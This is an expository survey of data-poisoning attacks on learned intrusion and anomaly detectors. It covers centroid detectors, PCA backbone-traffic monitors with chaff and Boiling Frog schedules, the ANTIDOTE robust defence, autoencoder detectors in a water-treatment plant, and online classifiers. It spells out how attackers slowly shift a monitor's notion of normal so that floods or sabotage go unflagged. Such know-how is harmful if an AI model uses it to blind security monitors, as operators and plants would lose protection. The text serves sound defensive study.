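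They first gave the attacker full control of the new data and tested the nearest-out rule with a window of 250 requests. They set the radius so that the detector flagged 0.1% of its honest training data. The attack succeeded for an instance of each of the 20 exploits after overwriting 2% to 35% of the window, or about 5 to 88 requests. The centre moved roughly half as fast as the average-out formula predicts, which they attributed to the approximations.

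They then calculated how much of the traffic an attacker would need if honest requests kept arriving. Turning the first bound around gives the critical fraction

ν = D/(1 + D),

where D is the distance from the target to the edge of the ball, in radii. They used 1,000 training requests and repeated the measurement ten times. The table shows four of the exploits, together with the approximate number of attack points each would take under full control with n = 1,000.

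| Exploit | Distance outside the ball, in radii | Attack points, average-out | Minimum attack points, unlimited memory | Critical traffic fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALT-N WebAdmin | 0.058 | 58 | 60 | 0.055 |
| PHP Include | 0.097 | 97 | 102 | 0.088 |
| IIS unicode | 0.153 | 153 | 165 | 0.133 |
| IIS 5.0 WebDAV | 0.179 | 179 | 196 | 0.152 |

The first and last rows are the extremes among the 20 exploits. The attacker must supply between 13 and 15 percent of the traffic for 15 of the exploits, and less than 10 percent for the other five. The paper's text gives a range of 5 to 20 percent, which is wider than its own figures support.

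All these targets lie so close to the ball that unlimited memory hardly helps the defender. Even for the farthest exploit, it raises the minimum number of points the attacker needs only from 179 to about 196.

The exploits are probably so close partly because of the scaling. Byte counts cannot be negative, so once each list is scaled to length one, no request can lie farther than √(1 + ‖c‖²) from the centre c, even if it shares no three-byte sequence with honest traffic. The radius must also be large enough to cover nearly all honest requests, including unusual ones. This leaves limited room outside the ball for any attack, so another way of representing requests might give quite different critical fractions.

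To choose a false positive limit, Kloft and Laskov poisoned an average-out detector with various values of ν and measured its false alarm rate on 500 held-out honest requests. They took the highest rate from ten runs of 10,000 steps and chose α = 0.005, a limit that would not keep interrupting normal operation. A much lower limit would switch off learning almost permanently, and a much higher one could let an attack go unnoticed.

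Next they simulated attacks near the predicted critical fractions. The WebDAV exploit, which targets an old Microsoft web server, needs a shift of about 0.18 radii and has a critical fraction of 0.152. The attack failed at ν = 0.14 and succeeded at ν = 0.16. The ALT-N exploit has a critical fraction of 0.055. The attack failed at ν = 0.045 (misprinted as 0.45 in the text) and succeeded at ν = 0.06.

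These are good results for such a simple formula, and Kloft and Laskov call the bounds "surprisingly tight in practice". But we cannot tell from these results which of the two bounds is more accurate, because with α = 0.005 the second bound gives lower critical fractions, 0.148 and 0.050, that also lie between those used in the failed and the successful attacks. Kloft and Laskov simulated only two of the 20 exploits this way, and they describe no run in which the false positive limit itself stopped an attack.

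### Drift and the attacker's share

The main weakness of the guarantee is its assumption that honest data stay centred on c₀. Detectors use a finite window because honest data drift. The experiments couldn't reveal this problem because they simulated honest traffic by repeatedly drawing from a fixed set of 500 requests in random order, which removed any drift that occurred during the ten days of recording.

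Part of the guarantee survives. If honest data move m radii towards the target and stay there, and the detector still accepts all of them, the push and the pull balance at

D = m + ν/(1 − ν).

The attacker can still add no more than ν/(1 − ν) to the honest movement, but he needs to add less if honest traffic is already moving towards his target. If it moves 0.1 radii towards the WebDAV exploit, he has to supply only the remaining 0.079, and the critical fraction drops from 15.2% to 7.3%. A patient attacker could wait for such a change. Drift in the other direction would help the defender, but the defender cannot count on it.

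The reset handles drift badly because the safe state may no longer describe honest traffic. After the shop added its search page, many honest requests were longer than the old limit. The false positive rate would have risen far above 0.5%, as it might under attack, and the detector would have gone back to its old average of 80. It would then have kept flagging honest customers until someone stepped in.

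How hard it is to supply 5 or 15 percent of the traffic depends on the site. Kloft and Laskov expect it to be prohibitively hard on highly visible sites, which seems right. But if the shop gets 100,000 honest requests a day, an attacker aiming at a target as far away as the WebDAV exploit needs 17,900 requests a day, or about one every five seconds. A target as close as the ALT-N exploit takes only one every 15 seconds. An ordinary computer can easily manage either rate.

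Web-wide figures are only a rough guide to ν. In 2025, Cloudflare blocked or otherwise dealt with 6% of the traffic on its network, because the traffic looked malicious or because customers had asked it to. Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic* gives a much higher figure from the security company Thales, which counts all kinds of harmful automated traffic. Both figures combine traffic from many unrelated senders, most of whom are surely not trying to poison a detector. Still, a few percent of unwanted traffic would hardly stand out on many sites.

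### Measuring false positives

The false positive limit works only if the defender knows the false positive rate. Kloft and Laskov could easily measure it in their experiments because they had 500 requests that they knew to be honest. The measurement was still coarse, since a rate of 0.005 corresponds to two or three of those requests. When the detector is in use, the defender knows only which requests it has flagged, not which of those were honest.

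They propose storing new training data before learning from them. The detector collects requests in a cache, for example for 24 hours, and updates the centre only when there are enough to estimate the false positive rate confidently. On a busy system this may take much less than a day. The shop's cache is large enough, since 100,000 honest requests at a rate of 0.5% would produce about 500 false alarms, give or take 22. The delay also gives the defender time to clean the data before training, which is called sanitisation.

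But even with a larger cache, the shop cannot tell which requests are honest. The attacker's poisoning requests all fall inside the ball, so they count as normal traffic and lower the measured false positive rate. If he supplies 14% of the requests, a true rate of 0.5% is measured as 0.43%. He can also send junk to set off alarms, which Kloft and Laskov call a "red herring" attack and do not analyze. About 500 junk requests a day would push the shop's detector over its limit and stop it from learning, unless someone checked the alarms by hand. A separate stock of requests known to be honest would avoid both problems, but the shop would have to keep replacing it as its traffic changed, and check each new request before adding it.

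## Slow poisoning of a network traffic monitor, and the ANTIDOTE defence

A centroid detector describes normal data by a single point, and an attacker defeats it by moving that point. Other detectors also learn the shape of normal data, such as which measurements tend to rise and fall together, and an attacker can distort that shape instead. Researchers at Berkeley and Intel tried this on a traffic monitor for large computer networks. The monitor retrains every week on the traffic it has just recorded.

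### How the monitor detects a flood

A backbone network carries internet traffic over long distances. Abilene, a backbone that served mainly American universities, had 12 nodes in 2004. A flow is all the traffic that enters at one particular node and leaves at another, or at the same one, so Abilene had 12 × 12 = 144 flows. An operator wants to know when a flow suddenly increases, because this may be a denial-of-service attack, a flood of traffic meant to put its target out of action. Measuring every flow takes a lot of resources. Measuring the total traffic on each link between nodes takes far fewer, but each link carries many flows, so a spike in one of them can go unnoticed.

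*Diagnosing Network-Wide Traffic Anomalies* (Lakhina, Crovella and Diot, 2004) presented a way to detect such spikes from the link counts alone. Traffic on different links follows common patterns, such as the daily cycle. In two backbones with more than 40 links each, three or four patterns accounted for most of the variation. The researchers extracted these patterns with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most.

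Each time slot gives one data point x, with one coordinate per link. PCA subtracts the average c and finds the direction of length 1 along which the points are most spread out:

v₁ = argmax over ‖w‖ = 1 of Σₜ (w·(xₜ − c))².

The next component is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. The detector treats the first K components as normal, with K = 4 for Abilene. If the columns of V are these components, the part of a new measurement that they cannot account for is

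e = (I − VVᵀ)(x − c),

and the detector raises an alarm when ‖e‖² exceeds a threshold Q. On a busy Monday morning, traffic rises on many links in the usual proportions, so the remainder e stays small. A flood along one flow affects only the links on its route. This doesn't fit the usual patterns, and the remainder is large.

### How added variance turns the normal direction

Suppose a network has only two links, A and B, and the detector keeps one component. Traffic on the two links varies independently, with a standard deviation of 10 units on A and 6 on B. The direction of greatest variance runs along A, so the remainder is the distance of B's traffic from its average. If the operator sets the alarm at three times B's standard deviation, or 18 units, a flood that raises B's traffic 20 units above its average triggers it.

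An attacker who plans this flood can send useless traffic, called chaff, over link B during the week before retraining. He varies the amount with a standard deviation of 6 and sends more when A is busy, for a correlation of 0.8 with A's traffic. This doubles B's variance from 36 to 72 and gives the two links a covariance of 0.8 × 6 × 10 = 48. The direction of greatest variance turns from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6), about 37 degrees towards B.

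The variance along the new direction is 136, which leaves 172 − 136 = 36 for the remainder. The remainder's standard deviation is still 6, and the alarm threshold is still 18. But part of a flood on B now lies along the normal direction, so a flood of 20 units leaves a remainder of only 0.8 × 20 = 16, and the detector misses it because 16 is below the threshold.

While B varies less than A, chaff unrelated to A's traffic leaves the normal direction unchanged and helps the attacker only by raising the threshold. Once the chaff's standard deviation exceeds 8, B has the larger variance and the normal direction jumps to B. A flood of any size on B then leaves no remainder.

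### The attack on Abilene traffic

In *Antidote* (2009), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues tested this kind of poisoning on traffic recorded from Abilene, and Nelson describes the experiments at length in his thesis. The attacker controls some customers' computers at one node, or a router there. He sends chaff along the flow he will later flood. He can't delay or remove honest traffic, and he doesn't falsify the traffic counts, because inconsistent reports from neighbouring nodes could expose him.

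Kloft and Laskov's attacker adds his own data points. Huang, Joseph and colleagues call this an insertion model, and contrast it with an alteration model, in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011), which shares its title with the later NIST taxonomy. The traffic monitor gets exactly one point per time slot, so its attacker cannot insert any, but he can alter every point a little. The traffic fraction ν therefore doesn't describe his budget. Nelson measures it by how much the chaff raises average traffic on the links that the poisoned flow uses.

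Nelson compares three levels of knowledge. An uninformed attacker tosses a coin in each time slot to decide whether to add a fixed amount of chaff. A locally informed attacker sees the current traffic x on the link where his chaff enters the network, and adds

(max{0, x − α})^θ,

where α is usually the average traffic and θ sets the strength. With θ = 1, he doubles every excess over the average. Since many links are busy at the same hours, his chaff probably rises and falls with the main traffic patterns, as in the two-link example.

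A globally informed attacker knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic, and can add chaff anywhere. Nobody could do this in practice, but it gives an idea of how bad the attack could get. In Nelson's approximate solution, the attacker puts all his chaff on the links of the flow he means to flood, rather than poisoning one of the few huge flows that dominate the principal components and then flooding a smaller flow that shares some of its links.

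The recordings covered 24 weeks in 2004, with 2,016 five-minute slots per week and 54 link measurements per slot. Most of the experiments used two consecutive weeks in August, one for training and one for testing, because the detector missed the fewest attacks in those weeks. The researchers simulated a flood of fixed size on each of the 144 flows in every slot of the test week, 290,304 floods in all.

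When trained on clean data, the detector missed 3.67% of the flooding attacks. Two flows between Chicago and Los Angeles were easy to flood unnoticed even without poisoning, because they lay close to the directions the detector treated as normal. When chaff raised average traffic on the target's links by 10%, the locally informed attacker escaped detection 28% of the time, the globally informed one 38%, and the uninformed one less often than either. With about 30% added traffic, the globally informed attacker escaped detection 90% of the time, but Nelson notes that so much chaff would probably expose the attacker.

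An attacker who controlled one node thus got most of the benefit of seeing the entire network. An earlier version of the study, *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008), gave 24% instead of 28% for the local attack and reported that keeping more principal components did not help. Changing the alarm threshold would not have helped either, because at 20% added traffic the detector's trade-off between detected floods and false alarms was, on average, close to that of random guessing.

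### The Boiling Frog attack

A sudden rise of 10% or 20% in a link's traffic may attract attention. The Boiling Frog attack, named after the folk tale about a frog in slowly heated water, spreads the rise over several weekly retrainings. The attacker starts with a little chaff and increases the amount each week. The detector discards the time slots it flagged before each retraining, so the attacker needs most of the chaff to pass as normal. Each week's chaff turns the normal directions slightly, so the detector accepts more the next week. Kravchik and Shabtai adapted the name for *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), their work on neural detectors in industrial plants.

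Nelson reports four schedules, in which average traffic on the attacked links grew by 1%, 2%, 5% or 15% a week. With 15% growth, the share of missed floods rose from 3.67% to over 70% in three weeks. With 5% growth it reached 50% in three weeks, and with 2% it passed 50% within ten weeks. The detector's own filter gave little protection, rejecting only about 5% of the chaff in the three slower schedules. In the fastest schedule it rejected much more at first, but after about a month this had also fallen to about 5%.

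An attacker who poisoned the detector for only one week had to increase traffic by about 18% to make it miss half the floods. Nelson contrasts this with the slow attack's 5% weekly increase, and *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, a shorter paper from the same group, says the slow attack greatly reduces the volume of chaff. But three weekly increases of 5% compound to 15.8%, which is not far below 18%. The slow attack's main advantage seems to be that traffic never rises by more than 5% from one week to the next. An operator who compared this week's traffic with last month's would have almost as good a chance of noticing the slow attack as the fast one.

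The traffic in these multi-week tests was artificial. The researchers fitted daily and weekly cycles to the Abilene recordings, then added random noise and occasional harmless spikes, so that the underlying pattern never changed. They did this because PCA often performed poorly from one week to the next on the real recordings, even without an attacker. Nelson argues that a detector which fails under ideal conditions would probably fail in more realistic ones. That seems right about the weakness itself, but the exact percentages may not carry over, since ordinary drift in traffic could hide the chaff or undo some of its effect. The poor results on the real recordings also suggest that poisoning was not the operator's only problem. Ringberg, Soule and colleagues (2007), in *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, had already found the method difficult to tune in practice.

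### Robust statistics and ANTIDOTE

A few distant points can distort PCA because it measures spread by variance, which squares each point's distance from the mean. Robust statistics is the study of estimates that a minority of bad data cannot move far. Statisticians rate an estimate's robustness by its breakdown point, the fraction of the data that an adversary must control to change the estimate as much as he likes. One point is enough to do this to a mean, even in a large data set, but a median requires half of them.

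In the shop example, the 5,000 huge requests that raised the unfiltered average request length from 80 to about 151 would have raised the median only to 80.3, if the lengths of honest requests are spread evenly from 40 to 120.

Spread has a robust measure too, the median absolute deviation (MAD):

MAD = medianᵢ |rᵢ − median(r)|.

For the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the median is 3 and the distances from it are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, so the MAD is 1. Replacing the 5 with 500 leaves the MAD at 1 but raises the standard deviation from 1.6 to 222.

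ANTIDOTE, the defence that Rubinstein, Nelson and their co-authors built, looks for the directions with the largest MAD instead of the largest variance. It also replaces the average c with a multidimensional median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data. The MAD version of PCA lacks the fast, exact solution that ordinary PCA has, so ANTIDOTE uses PCA-GRID, an approximate search developed by Croux and colleagues. The search starts from one direction and tries a grid of angles between it and each coordinate axis. It keeps the direction with the largest MAD, then repeats with a finer grid. After finding one component, it removes that component from the data and looks for the next.

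The second change concerns the alarm threshold. The original formula assumes that remainders follow a bell curve, but the researchers found that large remainders were more common than this. They fitted a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, to the squared remainders. If the operator accepts a false alarm rate β below one half, the new threshold is

Q = m + b ln(1/(2β)),

where m is the median of the squared remainders and b is a measure of their spread based on the MAD. For β = 0.001, this gives m + 6.2b. The two changes belong together. On ordinary PCA's remainders the old and new thresholds were nearly equal, but on PCA-GRID's the old one was far too low and would have flagged a great deal of honest traffic.

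### Results with and without poisoning

On clean data, ANTIDOTE did slightly worse than ordinary PCA, a loss Nelson calls insignificant. Nelson compares the two by the area under a curve that plots detected floods against false alarms, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing. With only 5% added traffic, ANTIDOTE was ahead, and at 10% it was better for most of the 144 flows. Where ordinary PCA was better, both detectors were close to perfect. The two flows between Chicago and Los Angeles were no longer easy targets under ANTIDOTE, but a flow at the Washington node remained moderately vulnerable under both methods.

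For a given amount of chaff in a single week, ANTIDOTE missed about half as many floods as PCA. Against the local attacker with 10% added traffic, it would therefore miss around 14% of floods, still nearly four times PCA's miss rate on clean data.

Slow poisoning also became less effective. The table combines Nelson's results with the compounded rise in traffic.

| Weekly growth | Duration | Total rise in traffic on the attacked links | Floods missed by PCA | Floods missed by ANTIDOTE |
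|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 weeks | 22% | over 50% | under 20% |
| 5% | 3 weeks | 16% | 50% | peaks within a few weeks, then falls |
| 15% | 3 weeks | 52% | over 70% | peaks within a few weeks, then falls |

The fast schedules lost their effect because ANTIDOTE rejected more of the chaff as it grew, whereas PCA adapted to it. A patient attacker still gains something from the slow schedules. ANTIDOTE rejected a nearly constant 9% or so of their chaff, and the share of missed floods rose gradually, although it seemed to level off eventually.

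The ranking of the single-week attackers also changed. Globally informed chaff, the most effective against PCA, was the least effective against ANTIDOTE, but the coin-tossing attacker did as well against ANTIDOTE as against PCA. Nelson explains that the coin-tossing attacker's chaff shifts roughly half the data by a constant amount, so no method can easily tell the original traffic from the shifted traffic. Half is also the MAD's breakdown point. A robust estimate assumes that most of the data have not been tampered with, and an attacker who can alter every time slot can violate that assumption.

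The shop would have a similar problem if it used the median instead of the average. If the lengths of honest requests are evenly spread, the week of 118-character requests that raised the average to 83.8 would raise the median to 84.4. The median protects the shop from a few extremely long requests, but it does slightly worse than the average against many ordinary-looking ones.

### Attackers who know the defence

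Globally informed chaff did poorly against ANTIDOTE, but this is weaker evidence for the defence than it may appear, because the researchers had optimised that chaff against ordinary PCA. An attacker who knew about ANTIDOTE would choose different chaff. Nelson lists the worst possible attack on ANTIDOTE as an open question, and thinks an attack is unlikely to defeat the detector completely. He also leaves to later work the case where chaff is sent from several nodes at once.

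In the two-link network, ANTIDOTE's choice of directions offers no protection if the honest traffic and the chaff both follow bell curves. The MAD is then the same fraction of the standard deviation in every direction, so the direction with the largest MAD is also the one with the largest variance, and it turns by the same 37 degrees. However, the attacker can't send negative traffic, so he has to keep up a steady stream of chaff that he can vary both upwards and downwards. It is unclear whether he could sustain this on a real backbone.

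Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed attacks specifically to evade defences that remove suspicious training points before a classifier, such as a spam filter, is trained. One of the five defences they studied, an idea they credit to Rubinstein's group, resembles the traffic monitor. It finds the main directions of the training data and discards the points with the largest remainders. None of the existing attacks they tried got past the defences, but their own attacks raised the error on a set of Enron emails from 3% to 24% with 3% poisoned data. One of their methods places the poisoned points close together, so that each looks normal beside the others. A tight group may also pull one of the main directions towards itself, as chaff does.

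Koh and his co-authors did not test ANTIDOTE, because they used ordinary directions of greatest variance instead of PCA-GRID. But their results show that a defence that stops existing attacks can still fail against attacks designed to defeat it.

Other researchers have changed either the defence or the assumed attacker. *Robust High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2016) uses a robust factorisation to recover the true main directions from poisoned data, then removes hostile points before fitting a predictor. *Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations* (2019) proposes a form of PCA whose output changes little when an adversary perturbs the input. Its main version assumes clean training data, which is not guaranteed when a monitor retrains on live traffic. An appendix covers poisoned data.

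*On the Adversarial Robustness of Subspace Learning* (Li, Lai and Cui, 2019) studies the adversary closest to the attacker on Abilene. This adversary sees the whole data matrix and can then change all of it, within a limit on the total size of the changes. Earlier work on robust methods mostly assumed a few gross outliers or small noise everywhere. The paper derives the changes that turn the learned directions furthest, and finds that the best strategy depends on the limit and on how strongly the original data vary along each direction.

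## Neural detectors in industrial plants: two studies with different results

The traffic monitor on Abilene looked for straight-line relations between links. Machinery in a factory or waterworks is often less regular because pumps switch on and off and valves open in steps, so many researchers monitor it with neural networks. A common choice is the autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input into a smaller set of numbers and rebuild the input from them.

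Suppose a tank has one meter for inflow and another for water level. With the outlet closed, an inflow of 10 litres per second always raises the level by 2 millimetres per second. A network that has to represent both rates with a single number can learn this relation and recover both rates from that number. If the inflow meter shows 10 litres per second while the level falls, no single number can represent both readings under the learned relation, so the network reconstructs at least one inaccurately.

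An autoencoder detector treats a large error as a sign of an attack. If xₜⱼ is the reading of sensor j at time t and x̂ₜⱼ is the network's reconstruction, the error at time t is the largest gap on any sensor:

rₜ = maxⱼ |x̂ₜⱼ − xₜⱼ|.

The detector raises an alarm when r stays above a threshold τ for a set number of time steps in a row, so a brief spike does not trigger it.

Plants retrain these detectors because normal behaviour drifts. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) cites two recordings made at different times in the same test plant. Behaviour drifted so much between them that a detector trained on the older recording became useless.

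Their attacker controls a sensor. For example, he can make a tank overflow by reporting a low level while the tank is full, so that the controller keeps pumping. The controller and the detector both receive his false reading, so he cannot send the detector a separate, harmless reading. Before the attack, he sends milder false readings and waits for the plant to retrain the detector on them. The plant keeps only data that raised no alarm, so he must change the readings in small steps, as in the Boiling Frog attack. The researchers assume that he knows everything about the detector, including its retraining schedule.

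### Two ways to choose the poison

The simpler method is interpolation. The attacker starts from a harmless sequence of readings p and knows the attack sequence a that he eventually wants to send. Using his own copy of the detector, he tries

p + s(a − p)/2,

with s = 1 at first, which is halfway to the attack. If this raises an alarm, he reduces s and tries again. If it passes, he adds it to the training data, retrains the detector and continues from the new sequence. He stops when the attack itself no longer raises an alarm.

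The second method, back-gradient optimisation, treats the choice of poison P as one problem nested inside another:

minimise L(a, w*) over P, where w* minimises the training loss on the clean data and P together.

Here L(a, w*) is the detector's error on the attack, and w* are the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The attacker must also keep both the poison and normal data below the alarm threshold. Choosing P is difficult because it affects the error only through the weights, which training changes in many small steps. The method works backwards through these steps from the final weights, calculating at each one how a slight change in the poison would have altered the update. The attacker uses the accumulated result to adjust his readings.

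### The first study

Kravchik and Shabtai tested both methods in February 2020 on data from Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a small working six-stage water purification plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. The recordings contain 51 sensor and actuator values per second for seven normal days and four days with 36 attacks. Ten of the attacks falsified a sensor reading, in most cases the water level in a tank, and suited the experiment.

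For each attack, they built a small autoencoder that covered the attacked sensor and one related signal. They scaled normal readings to between 0 and 1 and set the threshold at 0.2. Neither method could hide any of the ten attacks at its recorded size, so they shrank the attacks and got four past the detector. One needed no poison because the shrunken attack was already below the threshold, but it failed when they lowered the threshold to 0.1. The other three needed one or two poison sequences each and failed when the model included two more related signals.

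Kravchik and Shabtai concluded that neural detectors for physical systems are more robust to poisoning than those used for images or malware. They suggested that the laws of physics make the readings depend on one another, and that a small network has too few weights for an attacker to change its response to one attack without disturbing its response to normal data.

### The second study

The paper with Battista Biggio appeared in December of the same year. It used the same two methods and basic network design, but all seven SWaT attacks that the researchers tried succeeded in at least one setting. The table shows how many attacks they hid and how many poison sequences this took. Sequence length is the number of consecutive time steps that the network rebuilds together.

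| Sequence length | Attacks hidden by interpolation | Poison sequences | Attacks hidden by back-gradient | Poison sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 of 7 | 1 to 11 | 6 of 7 | 1 |
| 10 | 6 of 7 | 1 to 31 | 5 of 7 | 1 to 9 |
| 20 | 6 of 7 | 4 to 35 | 5 of 7 | 5 to 21 |
| 30 | 6 of 7 | 5 to 39 | 4 of 7 | 9 to 11 |

These figures use a threshold of 0.2 for four of the attacks and 0.1 for the other three. At 0.2, two of those three needed only one or two poison sequences, whatever the length.

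The larger numbers of poison sequences might still protect a real plant. The experiments retrained the detector after each new sequence, so 39 sequences would take about nine months in a plant that retrained weekly. Kravchik and colleagues point out that in that time natural drift could undo the poison or an operator could notice it.

### Why the results differed

Neither the December paper nor its later extension cites the February paper or explains the reversal. Comparing the set-ups rules out some explanations, including that extra sensors protected the detector in February. For two attacks on the first tank, the December model covered exactly the four signals on which poisoning had failed in February and used the same threshold, yet interpolation hid both attacks with one or two sequences.

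Having few weights doesn't seem to have protected the detector either. The extended version, *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022), gives 68,160 weights for a detector with four signals and a sequence length of 20. With a length of 2 and layers shrunk in proportion, it would have about 700. Yet detectors with the shortest sequences were the easiest to poison. Longer sequences also contain more relations over time that the poison must preserve, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, but it doesn't support the idea that small networks are safer.

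The scaling of the readings may have mattered more. The last layer of the later detector applies tanh, whose values always lie between −1 and 1. The designers scaled normal readings to between −0.5 and 0.5, which left room for the output to follow a false reading outside the normal range. In the February paper, normal readings ran from 0 to 1. That paper does not name the function in its detector's last layer, but both papers cite the same earlier design. If that layer also used tanh, its output could never exceed 1, and no reading above 1.2 could pass at a threshold of 0.2, however much poison the attacker sent.

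This would explain why the four attacks that pushed a reading above its normal maximum failed in February even when made smaller, while three of the four that succeeded pushed a reading down. It also fits the tests on artificial sine waves. False readings above the top of the wave failed in February, when the wave filled the range from −1 to 1, but succeeded in December, when it filled only half of that range.

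The December attacks were also milder. The SWaT recordings do not show what an attacked sensor would have read without the attack, so the researchers recreated each attack by altering clean recordings. They changed a reading by at most the width of its normal range, but some recorded attacks were far larger. One, a false high level in the third stage, reached 1.81 on the February scale, or 1.31 on the December scale. The later detector could not have learned to accept that reading, because it also lies above 1.2.

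Part of the February result still holds, since poisoning has not hidden the most extreme recorded attacks. But Kravchik and Shabtai had drawn a conclusion about neural detectors of physical systems in general from the failure of two search methods in one setup. A failed search doesn't prove that no attack exists, and the same two methods succeeded within a year, after changes that had little to do with the physics of the plant.

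### Other detectors and a plant that reacts

The extended version also tested how much the attacker needs to know. Using artificial signals, the researchers calculated poison for a detector trained by plain gradient descent and tried it on detectors trained by two other common methods, Momentum and Adam. According to the text, 13 of 32 successful poisons still worked with Momentum and 9 with Adam. But the table lists only 16 successful poisons, so the rates are 81% and 56%, about twice those in the text. When the defender used a convolutional network instead of an autoencoder, the poison failed in all 70 settings, although it reduced the detector's error on the attack by a similar amount.

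Recordings also leave out how a real plant's controller would react to the poison. The controller would open valves and change pump speeds, and the attacker would have to account for the effects on other sensors. To study this, Kravchik and colleagues used a standard simulation of a chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process, and designed four attacks that would force the plant to shut down. The attacker needed one model to predict how the other readings would respond to his poison, and a second to predict whether the plant would shut down too early. He trained both on many simulated runs.

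All four attacks succeeded, with 4 to 11 poison sequences. Three raised no alarm, and the fourth raised one just before the shutdown, too late to help. The attacks used only interpolation because back-gradient optimisation had become too erratic. An attacker without an accurate simulation of the target would probably find this much harder.

### Defences

Lowering the threshold was the most direct defence. The researchers could reduce it to 0.05, a quarter of the value used in most tests, without causing false alarms on the SWaT data. At a threshold of 0.1, one attack that had needed only one or two poison sequences failed completely for sequence lengths of 10 or more.

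Longer sequences also helped, but slightly reduced accuracy. The usual measure is F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are genuine. It fell from 0.846 for single time steps to between 0.824 and 0.831 for sequence lengths of 10 to 40.

The third defence runs two detectors side by side, one with short sequences and one with long ones, and raises an alarm if either detects an anomaly. On artificial signals, the attacker needed 8 poison sequences to defeat the short-sequence detector alone and 5 to defeat the long-sequence one. The attack still succeeded against the pair, but it took 62.

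### Tests from 2026

Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, compared 11 detectors on SWaT. They inserted recorded attacks into the training data as normal examples, which could happen when a plant retrains its detector on badly checked logs. The best detector on clean data, an autoencoder with a memory for sequences, fell from an F1 score of 0.881 to about 0.440 when the inserted attacks amounted to 1% of the clean data. A plain autoencoder declined more slowly, from 0.867 to about 0.566 at 10%.

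These drops may overstate the danger, because the inserted readings and the test readings could come from the same incident, seconds apart. The attacker also had an easier task than in the Kravchik studies, since the inserted readings did not have to pass an alarm filter before entering the training data.

PCA lost at most 0.045 in the same tests. This does not show that plants should go back to it, because Ozbek and colleagues did not design their poison against any particular detector, and the poison that Rubinstein and his co-authors had earlier designed against PCA worked.

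A detector can also seem robust because it has learned very little. In *Online AutoML*, Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) poisoned five classifiers that learn from a stream of traffic between internet-connected devices. When they changed 40% of the training labels at random, one classifier's F1 score fell from 0.911 to 0.259, while two decision-tree methods stayed at exactly 0.914. The trees' accuracy of 94.2% and precision of 88.8% are what a program would score by giving every record the most common label. Changing 40% of the labels left that label the most common, so the attack could hardly lower the trees' scores.

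At the other extreme, a well-designed attack may need to poison very little data. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in network intrusion detectors by poisoning as little as 0.001% of the training data, or one record in 100,000. The detectors still worked almost normally on clean traffic.

Overall scores can hide damage in industrial detectors as well. In *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026), ten simulated sites trained a shared autoencoder on SWaT data, and three of them presented recorded attacks as normal operation. The share of targeted attacks that the detector caught fell by 11.7 percentage points, but its overall F1 score did not fall.

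Nijsse and colleagues propose checking training data against the physics of the plant before using it. A tank's level should rise when more water flows in than out, and a stopped pump should move no water. Excluding data that broke such rules removed 78% of the loss in detection, averaged over five ways of combining the sites' updates. The check would also suit a plant that trains alone. One of their examples is an attack from the Kravchik studies, in which the reported level of a tank falls while the flow meters show it filling. But the larger of their two sets of rules caught only 20 of 35 SWaT attacks, and an attacker can still get false readings into the training data by keeping them within the rules' tolerances.

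## Steering a classifier that learns from a live stream

All the detectors described so far learn what is normal from unlabelled data. Many online learners instead receive the correct label with each example, as when a mail filter learns from messages that users have marked as spam. Suppose the shop's staff label each request as a break-in (y = 1) or harmless (y = −1), and a classifier learns from these labels. The classifier represents each request as a list of numbers x, keeps a weight for each number in θ, and predicts a break-in when θ·x is positive.

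A common update rule for such a learner is online gradient descent:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇ℓ(θₜ, xₜ, yₜ).

The loss ℓ measures how badly the model fits the newest example, and the gradient ∇ℓ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The model takes a step the other way, and the learning rate η sets the length of the step. With the logistic loss, ln(1 + exp(−yθ·x)), the rule becomes

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + ηyₜxₜ / (1 + exp(yₜθₜ·xₜ)).

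Let θ = (0.5, 1) and η = 0.1, and suppose a request with x = (1, 0.5) arrives. Its score θ·x is 1, so the classifier predicts a break-in, but the staff mark it as harmless. The fraction 1/(1 + exp(−1)) is 0.731, so the weights change by −0.0731 × (1, 0.5) to about (0.427, 0.963), and the score falls to 0.91. If the request came from a customer, this is a useful correction. But an attacker could send harmless requests that have the same features as the break-in he is planning. If no other data arrived, 13 of them would bring the score below zero.

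The centroid detector's average-out rule is also online gradient descent. Its loss is half the squared distance from the centre to the new point, and its learning rate is 1/n.

The attacker's task is a control problem. The model's parameters θ are the state, the update rule describes how the state changes, and each poisoned example is a control input. The attacker chooses inputs that move the state to where he wants it and keep it there. Each input affects every later state, so he has to decide when to act as well as what to send.

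### Attacking the last model or all of them

Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, distinguished two kinds of attacker by their goals. A semi-online attacker cares only about the model at the end of the stream. This fits a system that is put to use only after learning from the stream in one pass. A fully-online attacker tries to maximize the total damage across all the models produced during the stream. This fits the shop, whose classifier makes predictions while it learns.

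In both cases, the attacker knows the whole stream in advance and may alter up to K of its examples, as long as every measurement stays between −1 and 1. He finds how changing one example would affect a later model by working back through the updates, as in the back-gradient method used on the water plant. If he maximises the classifier's error directly, he tends to get stuck at a model that gives every input the same answer, so he instead trains the model to fit examples with inverted labels.

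Wang and Chaudhuri tried three ways of choosing which examples to alter:

- Incremental repeatedly makes a small change to whichever example currently has the largest effect.
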